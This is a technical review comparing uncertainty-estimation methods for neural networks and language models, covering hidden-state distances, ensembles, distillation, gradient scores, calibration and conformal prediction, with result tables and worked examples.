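| Method | Autoencoder: distant region | Couette | Noise | Full model: distant region | Couette | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
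| Evidential | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.999 |
| Ensemble of six | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.574 | 0.720 |
| Dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 | – | – | – |

The Gaussian process and the evidential method were also faster than the ensemble, but the evidential method had the largest prediction error.

These results do not show that hidden states are better than ensembles. Ebert and colleagues trained all the recurrent networks on the hidden states of one autoencoder and then combined them with different autoencoders, which probably explains the ensemble's poor results on the full model. They also chose the Gaussian process's settings to separate familiar from unfamiliar data as clearly as possible, so its near-perfect scores are probably optimistic.

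The Gaussian process rated Couette flow as more unusual than random noise. Ebert and colleagues warn that such a simple flow may still be predictable, so the system could reject good forecasts.

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian posterior around the trained weights. Here it covered at most 30 last-layer weights and ignored correlations between them. Its AUROC of 0.004 (the paper's text gives 0.04, which would be nearly as bad) means it ranked Couette flow as more familiar than almost all the familiar data. This may be because the smooth flow produced small feature values, which give a small variance in the last-layer formula. A weight posterior this crude can do worse than a direct distance between hidden states.

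### A difference of degree or of kind?

Some researchers see hidden-state scores and weight posteriors as two ends of a scale. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) requires epistemic uncertainty to fall when new kinds of examples are added to the training data. Distance and density scores can meet this requirement because inputs similar to the new examples are then closer to the training data. The paper therefore accepts these scores as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, as long as the features have not collapsed.

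The best evidence for this view comes from *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026), which compares a posterior over the last layer with one over all the weights, using a linear approximation of the network around its trained weights. Across regression, classification and language tasks, the last-layer version gave equally good uncertainty estimates with much less computation, and often came close to a deep ensemble. The paper's theory, which covers randomly initialised networks, predicts that the last-layer version does worse only when training examples far outnumber the units in a layer. In the experiments, this disadvantage disappeared after training. The paper concludes that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves.

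The opposing view is that only variation across the weights can capture what a model has not learned. Gillis and Trappenberg object that last-layer methods ignore uncertainty about the features, and that single-network methods such as SNGP miss the differences between separate training runs. The experiments by Wilson and colleagues do not refute this, because both of their posteriors describe small changes around one trained network. But Gillis and Trappenberg also rate several distance-based methods among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, so their objection is mainly about what the scores represent.

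Varying the weights does not guarantee a good estimate either, as the translation ensembles that copied French sentences show. Liu and colleagues point out that if every member of an ensemble is overconfident far from the training data, so is their average. They recommend an ensemble of SNGP models, which combines each model's sensitivity to distance from the training data with the variation between training runs. Large models may pose another problem, because nominally independent members of an ensemble behaved like far fewer models in work by Kirsch (2025), cited by Gillis and Trappenberg.

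The evidence supports treating a hidden-state distance as a measure of uncertainty about the last layer, and often as a good warning of unfamiliar inputs, but not as a full substitute for a weight posterior. One could measure the gap by retraining a sequence-to-sequence model several times and comparing inputs with similar distances. If disagreement between the retrained models still predicted errors among those inputs, it would contain information that the distance does not.

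## How much computation do hidden-state methods save?

Because hidden-state methods cannot fully replace a weight posterior, much of the argument for using them is that they need fewer resources. An uncertainty method can add computation to training and to each prediction, take up storage, and require more labelled data. Which of these matters most depends on the application. A grid operator who makes one forecast an hour can run the model 100 times for each forecast, but a service that translates millions of sentences a day probably can't do that for each sentence.

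The table compares the main methods with one ordinary network. "Labels" means outputs that someone has marked as right or wrong. For the first three methods, the amounts of computation needed for training and prediction come from Gillis and Trappenberg.

| Method | Training | Each prediction | Storage | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of $K$ networks | $K$ times | $K$ runs | $K$ networks | None |
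| Dropout, $M$ runs | Same | $M$ runs | One network | None |
| Bayesian network, $M$ runs | About twice | $M$ runs | Two numbers per weight | None |
| Distance score | Same, plus one pass over a sample of training data | One run | One network, a mean and a matrix | None |
| Sampled hidden states, as in DiffLoad | About twice | $M$ decoder runs, plus the sampling | One network and a sampler | None |
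| Probe | Same, plus fitting the probe | One run | One network and a small probe | Hundreds or more |

Sampling doesn't always require repeated runs. FLUE, for instance, mixes hidden states from a single run.

### DiffLoad's training times

Wang and colleagues measured how long each method took to train on their ten building datasets.

| Method | Seconds | Relative to DeepAR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRU | 75.91 | 0.7 |
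| Dropout | 106.62 | 1.0 |
| DeepAR (plain probabilistic model) | 107.83 | 1.0 |
| DiffLoad, Cauchy output | 197.71 | 1.8 |
| DiffLoad, Gaussian output | 242.01 | 2.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 8,880.56 | 82 |
| Bayesian network | 20,064.76 | 186 |

DiffLoad trained 45 times as fast as the ensemble, but this comparison probably exaggerates its advantage. Wang and colleagues state that an ensemble's training time grows in proportion to the number of networks, but they do not say how many they used. Their ensemble took 82 times as long to train as DeepAR, which suggests either a very large ensemble or an inefficient implementation. An ensemble of five networks, the usual size, would take about 540 seconds at DeepAR's speed, only 2.7 times as long as DiffLoad. Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond five networks.

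The Bayesian network's training time is also surprising, since doubling the number of parameters should not make training take 186 times as long. The stopping rule may explain part of the increase. Training ended when the validation error stopped improving or after 300 passes through the data, so a method that improves slowly trains for longer. This may also explain why DiffLoad took 22% longer with a Gaussian output than with a Cauchy output, although the two networks are almost the same.

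DiffLoad loses its advantage when it makes predictions. Each forecast needs 100 samples, and the published algorithm repeats the encoder, the noise removal and the decoder for every one. The encoder could run just once, since it produces the same state each time, but the noise removal differs between samples and has to be repeated. With 20 steps per sample, 100 samples require 2,000 runs of the noise-removing network, and with 1,000 steps they require 100,000. An ensemble of five models needs five runs in total. DiffLoad's delay may still be short, because the networks are small and a graphics processor can handle the samples in parallel, but Wang and colleagues report only training times.

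### What a distance score costs

Suppose the hidden state has $d = 1{,}024$ entries, as in mBART, the translation model that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested. The covariance matrix has $1{,}024^2$, or about 1.05 million, entries, so multiplying its inverse by the centred hidden state takes about a million multiplications per input. mBART has 611 million weights and uses several hundred million multiplications to produce one token, so computing the distance adds less than 1% to the work of producing one token. Inverting the matrix takes roughly $d^3$, or a billion, multiplications, but it only has to be done once.

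Vazhentsev and colleagues also measured the time on an English–German test set mixed with shuffled sentences.

| Method | Running the model (s) | Computing the score (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 834.1 | 0.0 | 834.1 |
| Distance, encoder states | 150.3 | 2.0 | 152.3 |
| Distance, decoder states | 150.3 | 0.5 | 150.8 |
| Robust distance, encoder states | 150.3 | 14.6 | 164.9 |
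| Robust distance, decoder states | 150.3 | 20.1 | 170.4 |
| Differences between dropout translations | 4,053.0 | 57.1 | 4,110.1 |
| Ensemble of five | 9,532.9 | 0.0 | 9,532.9 |

One model takes 834.1 seconds to translate the sentences. Vazhentsev and colleagues count the distance methods' times on top of this, as an overhead of 18% to 20%. Nearly all of the plain distance's overhead is the 150.3 seconds spent running the model, apparently to extract the hidden states after translation. A system that saved these states while translating would need only 0.5 to 2.0 more seconds to compute the score, an overhead of at most 0.24%.

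The ensemble took 11.4 times as long as the single model, although five networks should take about five times as long. The table gives one time for all the ensemble scores together, so the extra time may come from the implementation. Even if the ensemble took only five times as long as one model, it would be far slower than the distance method. On question answering, the distance methods again took less than a second to compute the score itself.

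The savings in storage are just as large. At four bytes per number, mBART takes up 2.4 gigabytes, an ensemble of five takes 12.2, and the covariance matrix adds about 4 megabytes to a single model. Training also takes less computation, because a distance score needs one trained model instead of five. Vazhentsev and colleagues used about 1,400 GPU hours on their English–German experiments, including training the ensemble.

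More elaborate distance methods need more memory and computation. A nearest-neighbour search that stored one averaged state for each of the 5.9 million English–German training pairs would need 24 gigabytes. The newer method, which measures every token's distance at every layer, would need a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for each of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. These matrices would hold 537 million numbers and take up 2.1 gigabytes. Using them would add about 7% to the multiplications for each token.

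### Distilling an ensemble into one model

Some methods based on weights also need little computation, so comparing hidden-state methods only with full ensembles overstates their advantage. For example, in *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023) trained a single translation model to reproduce the disagreement within an ensemble.

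At each position, every network in the ensemble gives each word $k$ a score $z_k$, called a logit. The single model, or student, learns to predict how these scores vary. For each word it outputs a centre $\mu_k$ and a width $\sigma_k$, which define a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. For an ensemble of $M$ networks, the loss for one word is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|z_k^{(m)}-\mu_k|}{\sigma_k} + \ln\sigma_k.$$

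The best centre is the median of the ensemble's scores, and the best width is the scores' average distance from that median. If five networks give a word scores of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7, the student should predict a centre of 2 and a width of 1.4. To estimate uncertainty, the student runs once, draws several sets of scores from its predicted distributions and applies the mutual-information formula used for ensembles.

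Fathullah and colleagues reduced training time by using a snapshot ensemble, five copies of the model saved during one longer training run. Training the ensemble and the student together took about twice as long as training an ordinary model, compared with five times as long for a deep ensemble. The smaller student had 77.8 million parameters, compared with 60.9 million for an ordinary model and 304.5 million for the ensemble.

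The table shows AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar text from the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

| Unfamiliar text | English–German: deep ensemble | Student | English–Russian: deep ensemble | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical summaries | 0.619 | 0.731 | 0.532 | 0.634 |
| Reddit comments | 0.637 | 0.668 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| Wikipedia articles about Kyoto | 0.440 | 0.488 | 0.603 | 0.702 |

The student did better in all six tests and translated about as well as the deep ensemble. Its advantage may come partly from the Laplace distribution rather than from distillation. When Fathullah and colleagues fitted such distributions directly to the deep ensemble's scores, the ensemble's AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.721 on the medical text but fell from 0.637 to 0.561 on Reddit comments. Sentence length also played a part, because the ensemble became more confident as its translations got longer,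 which made long unfamiliar texts look familiar. The student's uncertainty hardly changed with length.

The student has features of both approaches. Its 16.9 million extra parameters are about the size of a second output layer, which would compute the widths from the decoder's hidden state. If that is what they are, training can make a hidden state carry information about disagreement between networks. Applying this method to an existing large language model would take a lot of computation because the model has to be retrained.

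### Approximations around the trained weights

Last-layer Laplace approximation needs no retraining, because it derives the width of its Gaussian posterior from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. For a model with a single numerical output, it mainly adds a $d \times d$ matrix, so it takes about as much computation as a distance score. Word prediction needs a much larger matrix. With 1,024 hidden entries and a vocabulary of 32,000, the last layer has 33 million weights, and their full covariance matrix would have about $10^{15}$ entries. A common approximation replaces it with two smaller matrices, one for the hidden state and one for the vocabulary, but the vocabulary matrix still has about a billion entries.

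Gillis and Trappenberg rate last-layer Laplace about the same as or worse than plain softmax confidence at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and much worse than the distance methods for classifiers. This is probably because last-layer Laplace usually lacks the constraints that the distance methods put on the hidden states.

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, avoid the matrix altogether. Let $g$ be the gradient of the predicted probability $p$ with respect to the weights. For small changes in the weights,

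$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx g^\top \mathrm{Cov}(w)\, g \approx \sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2.$$

The second step assumes that all the weights are equally uncertain and that their errors are uncorrelated. The score is then the squared length of the gradient. Computing it takes one backward pass through the model after it has generated an answer.

Computing the backward-pass score took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer on one H100 processor. Methods that sample further answers took 3 to 11 seconds, and Grünefeld and colleagues report a speed-up of 46 to 107 times. But the score was weak at detecting wrong answers. Its average AUROC across four language models was 0.52 on trivia questions and 0.55 on questions about common misconceptions. A simple score computed from the token probabilities, which needs no backward pass, reached 0.60 on both. Adding the backward-pass score to it raised these figures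 only slightly, to 0.61 and 0.63.

The equal-uncertainty assumption can also reverse which of two inputs ranks as more uncertain. For a linear output, the last layer's gradient is the hidden state, so that layer's score is the state's squared length, regardless of which directions the training data cover. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the points (3, 0) and (0, 1.5) have squared lengths of 9 and 2.25, but squared Mahalanobis distances of 2.25 and 9.

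Grünefeld and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the training data of language models are usually unavailable, and that estimating the covariance from substitute data can introduce its own bias. In a test with a news classifier, estimates based on a single topic understated the uncertainty on that topic. The same problem could affect distance scores fitted to substitute data.

### Comparing two copies of the same model

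Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but changes some answers. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested whether these changes reveal errors. An 8-bit copy of a model answered multiple-choice questions, and a 6-bit copy then processed the same questions. The uncertainty score was one minus the probability that the second copy gave to the first copy's answer. The second run read 76% as many bytes from memory as the first.

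For a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, the score had an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.682 for the entropy of the first copy's answer, which requires no extra computation. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the AUROCs were 0.766 and 0.767. Coarser copies did worse because they lost too much accuracy. Four 4-bit copies of the smaller model took as much computation as 2.17 extra runs, and the mutual information between them was no better than guessing.

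Khan and T found that an extra run was more useful when they gave the smaller model the same question with the answer options in a different order, which raised the AUROC to 0.732. The experiments simulated quantization and covered only small models and multiple-choice questions, so results might differ for larger models or open-ended answers.

### Where hidden-state methods still save computation

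Distance scores detect unfamiliar inputs with the least computation if a trained model and a sample of its training data are already available. They need no retraining, backward pass or second copy of the model. A distance based on encoder states can even reduce total computation, because the system can reject an input before running the decoder.

Probes take just as little compute to run. A linear probe on one hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B needs only 4,096 multiplications, so most of the work is in obtaining the labels. Sampling hidden states is least efficient when it requires many decoder runs, since a small ensemble or a distilled model may then need less compute per prediction.

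Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods that use the same amount of computation. This comparison is still missing for the methods that need the least computation, because the experiments on distillation, gradients and quantized copies did not include a distance score or a probe. It is therefore unclear whether a distilled model detects unfamiliar text better than a distance score computed from an ordinary model.

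Users of closed models can't apply these hidden-state methods directly, because providers usually return only text and sometimes token probabilities. Methods based on weights require at least as much access. Users can instead rely on the probabilities, if available, or pay for several answers and compare them. They can also run the text through an open model and use its hidden states, which adds one run of that model. The provider could make these extra runs unnecessary by computing the score itself and returning it with the answer.

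## When are the estimates calibrated?

A user cannot tell from a squared Mahalanobis distance of 700 or a reconstruction error of 0.3 how likely an output is to be right. To get a probability, developers have to fit a function from score to outcome on labelled held-out outputs, even if computing the score requires no labels.

### From a score to a probability

Temperature scaling, which also appeared in the tests of ST-τ, divides the scores $z_k$ that enter the softmax by a single number $T$:

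$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Developers choose the $T$ that gives the correct held-out answers the highest probability. If one of two options leads by 4 points, its probability is 0.98 at $T = 1$ and 0.88 at $T = 2$. Because $T$ is a single number, fitting it takes few labels, and it never changes which option comes first. But the method needs scores that already behave like log-odds, as softmax or probe scores do.

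A distance $s$ is not on a probability scale. Platt scaling converts it to a probability by fitting a logistic curve, $p = \sigma(a - bs)$, which has two parameters instead of one.

Isotonic regression allows a curve of any shape, as long as the probability of a correct output never rises as the distance grows. Suppose five held-out outputs, in order of increasing distance, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The probability would rise between the third and fourth outputs, so the method averages those two and assigns probabilities of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With so few examples, the data can't support the certainty of the 1s and the 0.

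### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers or an interval that contains the truth with a chosen probability. For a forecast $\hat y$ with a predicted error $\hat z$ computed from the hidden state, it works as follows:

1. For each of $n$ held-out cases, compute the actual error relative to the predicted one, $r_i = |y_i - \hat y_i| / \hat z_i$.
2. Sort these ratios and take the $k$-th smallest as $q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of misses.
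3. Report the interval $\hat y \pm q \hat z$ for each new case.

With 99 held-out cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest ratio. If $q$ is 1.8, a forecast of 500 megawatts with a predicted error of 5 gets an interval from 491 to 509.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely. The new ratio is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, or 90% here. This overall coverage holds even if $\hat z$ is poor, but the intervals will then be needlessly wide for some cases and too narrow for others.

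That coverage is an average over all cases. If nine days in ten are ordinary, a 90% interval can cover 95% of outcomes on ordinary days and only 45% on the rest. Exchangeability also fails for data with trends or seasons, so ratios from spring data do not guarantee coverage in a July heatwave.

### What recalibration changes

Suppose a model gives 100 outputs a confidence of 0.9 and another 100 a confidence of 0.6, but only 70 of the first group and 40 of the second are right. Its expected calibration error is 0.2, because confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.2 in both groups. Platt scaling or isotonic regression can remove the error by mapping 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.4. Temperature scaling of the odds of being right cannot remove it, because no temperature moves a confidence from above 0.5 to below it.

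The table follows this example, with ties counted as half in the AUROC.

| Confidences | Share right | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 70% and 40% | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.265 |
| Remapped to 0.7 and 0.4 | 70% and 40% | 0 | 0.65 | 0.225 |
| 0.55 for every output | 70% and 40% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.248 |
| Remapped, new data | 50% and 20% | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.245 |

Remapping does not change the ranking. In the last row, the data is harder and the model's accuracy falls by 20 points in both groups. The calibration error returns to 0.2, but the AUROC rises slightly, so someone who monitors only the AUROC would not notice the problem.

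The third row shows the opposite failure. A constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy has no calibration error, but it is useless for deciding which outputs to trust. The Brier score penalises both failures. If $a_g$ is the share of right outputs in group $g$, $c_g$ their confidence and $n_g$ their number, then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}(c_g - a_g)^2 + \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,a_g(1-a_g).$$

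The first sum measures miscalibration, and remapping can reduce it to zero. The second is small only if the score sorts outputs into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Lowering it requires a more informative score.

### Does the hidden state separate right from wrong?

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, looked for such a score in the path that a hidden state takes through the layers. Each layer's feed-forward block adds a vector $m_\ell$ to the state. They described the sequence of these vectors with eleven features per layer, such as the ratio of net movement to total path length,

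$$\frac{\lVert m_1 + \dots + m_\ell \rVert}{\lVert m_1 \rVert + \dots + \lVert m_\ell \rVert},$$

which is 1 if all updates point the same way and close to 0 if they cancel out. A sparse logistic regression then predicted errors from these features and from their products with the model's highest answer probability.

The test covered nine language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and five multiple-choice datasets. Its measure, AURC, is the error rate among the answers a system keeps, averaged over every number of answers it could keep. The probe had a lower AURC than the highest answer probability on 41 of the 45 pairs of model and dataset. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, AURC on exam questions fell from 50.5% to 28.7%. On a reading-comprehension set where the probabilities already ranked answers well, no model improved by as much as one percentage point.

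AURC depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibrating the answer probabilities would not have closed the gap. The improvement in ranking is therefore real, but despite the paper's title, it does not establish that the probe's scores are calibrated, and the training makes that unlikely. Eusebi and colleagues gave right and wrong answers equal total weight, as if the model were wrong half the time. If it is actually wrong 10% of the time, this multiplies the predicted odds of an error by nine, and an answer with a 10% chance of being wrong gets a score of 50%. A remapping fitted on held-out answers could correct this, but it would have to be refitted for each task because the probe is specific to one model and task. In preliminary tests on new datasets, the probe beat the answer probability only some of the time.

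In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) measured both properties. They wrote physics problems in sets of four that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. A set counted as sensitive if changing the detail lowered the model's log probability for the correct answer by at least 0.5, which cuts the probability by about 40% or more. A probe on a hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B predicted which sets were sensitive, so it predicted unstable confidence rather than wrong answers.

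| Predictor | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.760 | 0.204 | 0.104 |
| Token entropy, fitted on the same labels | 0.727 | 0.214 | 0.091 |
| Probe combined with nine other features | 0.772 | 0.224 | 0.171 |

The probe had a better Brier score than entropy but a worse calibration error, which is possible because better separation also improves the Brier score. The combined predictor ranked the sets best but had by far the worst calibration error.

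However, 135 sets are too few to reliably distinguish the first two rows. The 95% interval for the difference in AUROC runs from −0.074 to 0.141. Dividing the 135 sets evenly into ten confidence groups leaves only 13 or 14 in each, so even a perfectly calibrated predictor would have a calibration error of roughly 0.1 by chance. In another run, the same kind of probe had a calibration error of 0.093, almost the same as entropy's.

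### When the data change

A mapping fitted on held-out examples may not hold for other data. This is a particular problem for distances, because they are meant to detect inputs outside the range of those examples. If all held-out distances are below 900, isotonic regression gives a French sentence at 5,000 the same probability as an English one at 900. A logistic curve would give the French sentence a lower probability, but only by extrapolating.

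*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, 2019), an early benchmark of classifiers, found that recalibration after training fell short when the data shifted, but that some methods that average over several models performed well.

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels and colleagues tested whether hidden-state methods do better. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. They also trained networks to label every pixel of simulated midday street scenes, and tested them as the sun went down and it began to rain. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions.

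| Method | 10 classes, corrupted | 100 classes, corrupted | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| Density of hidden states | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |
| Density, network also trained to reconstruct its input | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.744 |

The two density methods fit Gaussians to the hidden states and are closely related to Mahalanobis distance. On simulated driving, the plain version was worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only single-run method that consistently beat softmax entropy, although the two were practically tied on simulated driving. They argue that a hidden state's location carries information about whether the prediction is correct, but also a lot of unrelated information. SNGP is less affected because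 it takes its uncertainty from the predictions.

Postels and colleagues call this property calibration, but they measured only ranking, because most of these scores are not probabilities. Their result is a more serious problem for later recalibration than a high calibration error would be. If accuracy falls evenly, as in the worked example, new labels can repair the mapping, and a hundred labels per group would estimate each group's accuracy to within about ten percentage points. But if the shift changes the order of the scores, no mapping that preserves the order can help. The experiments used images, so the size of the effect may differ for text.

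Developers can try to prepare for a shift in advance. According to *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024), one earlier method fitted the mapping on held-out images with added noise. This helped on shifted data, but on ordinary images the calibration was worse than with no mapping. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) instead estimates how strong the shift is by comparing the model's outputs on new, unlabelled images with its outputs on deliberately corrupted familiar ones. That can work only if the shift is detectable from the outputs. If a translation model copied French sentences with high confidence, its outputs would give a misleading estimate of the shift.

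Conformal guarantees can also fail when the model's settings change, not only when its inputs do. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tests eight small language models on four datasets, varying the number of bits per weight and the sampling temperature after calibration while keeping the task the same. These changes alter the scores and so break exchangeability, and tests that use the same settings throughout substantially overstate how reliable the system will be in use. A developer who compresses a model to save memory therefore has to calibrate it again. Distances and probes probably need recalibrating too, since compression also changes the hidden states.

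A better score can limit the damage from domain shift. Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, built conformal sets for question answering from a score that measures, layer by layer, how much seeing the input changes the entropy of the model's predictions. This score balanced coverage and set size better than scores based on the output text, most clearly when calibration and test questions came from different domains. The formal guarantee does not apply in that case, so this advantage is empirical and may not carry over to other domains.

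### Tokens, claims and whole sequences

Confidence estimates can be calibrated for one unit of text, such as tokens, and badly wrong for another, such as whole sequences. Suppose each of ten tokens has a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the whole sequence is right 35% of the time. If they always occur together, it is right 90% of the time. The token confidences are calibrated in both cases, but multiplying them gives the correct probability for the sequence only when the errors are independent.

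In *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization* (2023), Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues measured calibration at both levels. They fine-tuned T5 on BBC articles, CNN and Daily Mail articles, and Reddit posts, and combined it with SNGP, ten dropout runs or an ensemble of ten models. The table shows averages over the three datasets. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a reference summary.

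| Method | Calibration error, sequences | Calibration error, tokens | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.00110 | 0.605 | 36.05 |
| SNGP | 0.00171 | 0.631 | 36.21 |
| Dropout | 0.00042 | 0.476 | 35.09 |
| SNGP with dropout | 0.00039 | 0.489 | 35.66 |
| Ensemble | 0.00088 | 0.606 | 36.45 |
| SNGP with ensemble | 0.00070 | 0.605 | 36.90 |

The average errors give little support to Zablotskaia and colleagues' view that SNGP improves calibration, which they base on the low errors of the two combinations. SNGP alone increased both errors, and adding it to dropout lowered one slightly and raised the other. Dropout accounts for most of the improvement, but it also reduced quality somewhat. On Reddit posts, it lowered ROUGE-1 from 26.14 to 24.27.

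Neither column is much help in deciding whether to trust a summary. For the first column, a sequence counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly, which almost never happens, so accuracy is close to zero. The product of many token probabilities is also close to zero, which is mostly why the errors in this column are tiny. For the second column, a token counted as right only if the reference had the same token in the same position. If the reference is "police have arrested two men" and the model writes "the police have arrested two men", every token is counted as wrong. This probably explains the huge errors in the second column.

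The results for SNGP are different when the estimates are used to rank summaries. When Zablotskaia and colleagues discarded the summaries each model was least confident in, the SNGP ensemble generally kept better ones than the plain ensemble on all three datasets. One could turn such a ranking into useful probabilities by having people judge whether each summary is acceptable and fitting the mapping to those judgements. A system that flags individual claims would need labels for claims, because a mapping fitted on whole answers can't identify which sentence is wrong.

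### Errors that build up over a forecast

A model that feeds each prediction back in as its next input passes on its errors. Suppose each step adds an independent error with a variance of 1 and earlier errors persist. After 24 steps, the standard deviation of the total error is $\sqrt{24}$, or about 4.9. An interval that covers 90% of outcomes after one step would cover 26% after 24.

*A Monte Carlo Framework for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Sequence Prediction* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies calibration in a network that turns an image into a sequence. An encoder compresses the image into 256 numbers, which become the first hidden state of an LSTM. The LSTM then generates the sequence one element at a time, sampling each from its own predicted probabilities. Repeating this 100 times with fixed weights gives 100 possible sequences. The 5th and 95th percentiles of an event's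 time across these sequences form a 90% interval.

The networks used a screenshot to predict when the player would next score in five Atari games. In a sixth, artificial dataset, they used a photograph of a face to predict when a simulated patient would die. The networks were overconfident, most severely at the start of the sequence, so Yang and colleagues added a penalty on large softmax inputs during training, mainly for the first few steps. The table shows how many outcomes the 90% intervals covered, and how wide the intervals were relative to the average time until the event.

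| Dataset | Coverage, no penalty | Width | Coverage, penalty | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 34% | 0.74 | 71% | 2.17 |
| River Raid | 45% | 1.07 | 83% | 1.87 |
| Bank Heist | 71% | 1.83 | 92% | 2.81 |
| H.E.R.O. | 23% | 0.37 | 69% | 0.90 |
| Road Runner | 26% | 1.24 | 75% | 2.93 |
| Simulated patients | 28% | 0.13 | 72% | 1.04 |

Coverage rose on all six datasets but was still well below 90% on four of them. The intervals also became much wider, and point forecasts got worse on five datasets. The ranking hardly changed. On Seaquest, the calibration error of the predicted actions fell from 0.044 to 0.028 while the AUROC stayed at 0.87.

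Early errors harmed calibration the most. In H.E.R.O., a penalty on the first 0.2 seconds improved calibration for about five seconds. When Yang and colleagues penalised only the first step in Seaquest, coverage reached 50%, but it reached only 36% when they instead penalised a single step three, six or nine seconds later. It is therefore worth calibrating the first steps of a long forecast before adjusting the later ones.

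*HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) learns the errors of a forecasting network without changing the network. It assumes that similar situations lead to similar errors. It describes a situation by the starting point, the current predicted state and the number of steps so far, and a small encoder compresses this into four numbers. An attention mechanism compares these numbers with those of 2,000 stored situations and draws 1,000 of the stored errors, favouring the most similar situations. If the forecast is 10 and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the drawn errors are −2 and 4, the 90% interval runs from 8 to 14. The interval can shrink again later in the forecast if the network was usually accurate in similar situations, whereas methods that pass uncertainty from step to step tend to keep widening it.

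On five simulated physical and biological systems with three noise levels each, HopCast had an average calibration error of 0.046, compared with 0.075 for the best way of passing an ensemble's uncertainty forward. This error is the sum of squared gaps between stated and actual coverage over nine intervals, so the typical gaps were about 7 and 9 percentage points. HopCast's intervals were also narrower on average. However, one of the five systems accounted for three quarters of HopCast's total error, and on that system the ensemble was better calibrated at every noise level.

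Shahid and Fleming tuned HopCast by hand until its intervals were neither too narrow nor too wide. If they used the evaluation data for this, the reported errors are optimistic. The method also works only for forecasts no longer than those it was trained on, with the same time between steps.

Their calibration error appears to pool all time steps, which can hide poor coverage at longer horizons. For example, 90% intervals that cover every outcome in the first 12 hours but only 80% in the next 12 would look perfectly calibrated, because their average coverage is 90%. Forecasters therefore need to report coverage separately for each horizon. DiffLoad's results tables don't report coverage at all.

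Conformal prediction can set a separate $q$ for each hour, but the 90% coverage then applies to each hour separately. If misses were independent, all 24 hours would fall inside their intervals on only 8% of days. A grid operator who needs the whole day covered can instead score each held-out day by its largest ratio. The resulting intervals are wider, but they contain the entire day with 90% probability if the days are exchangeable.
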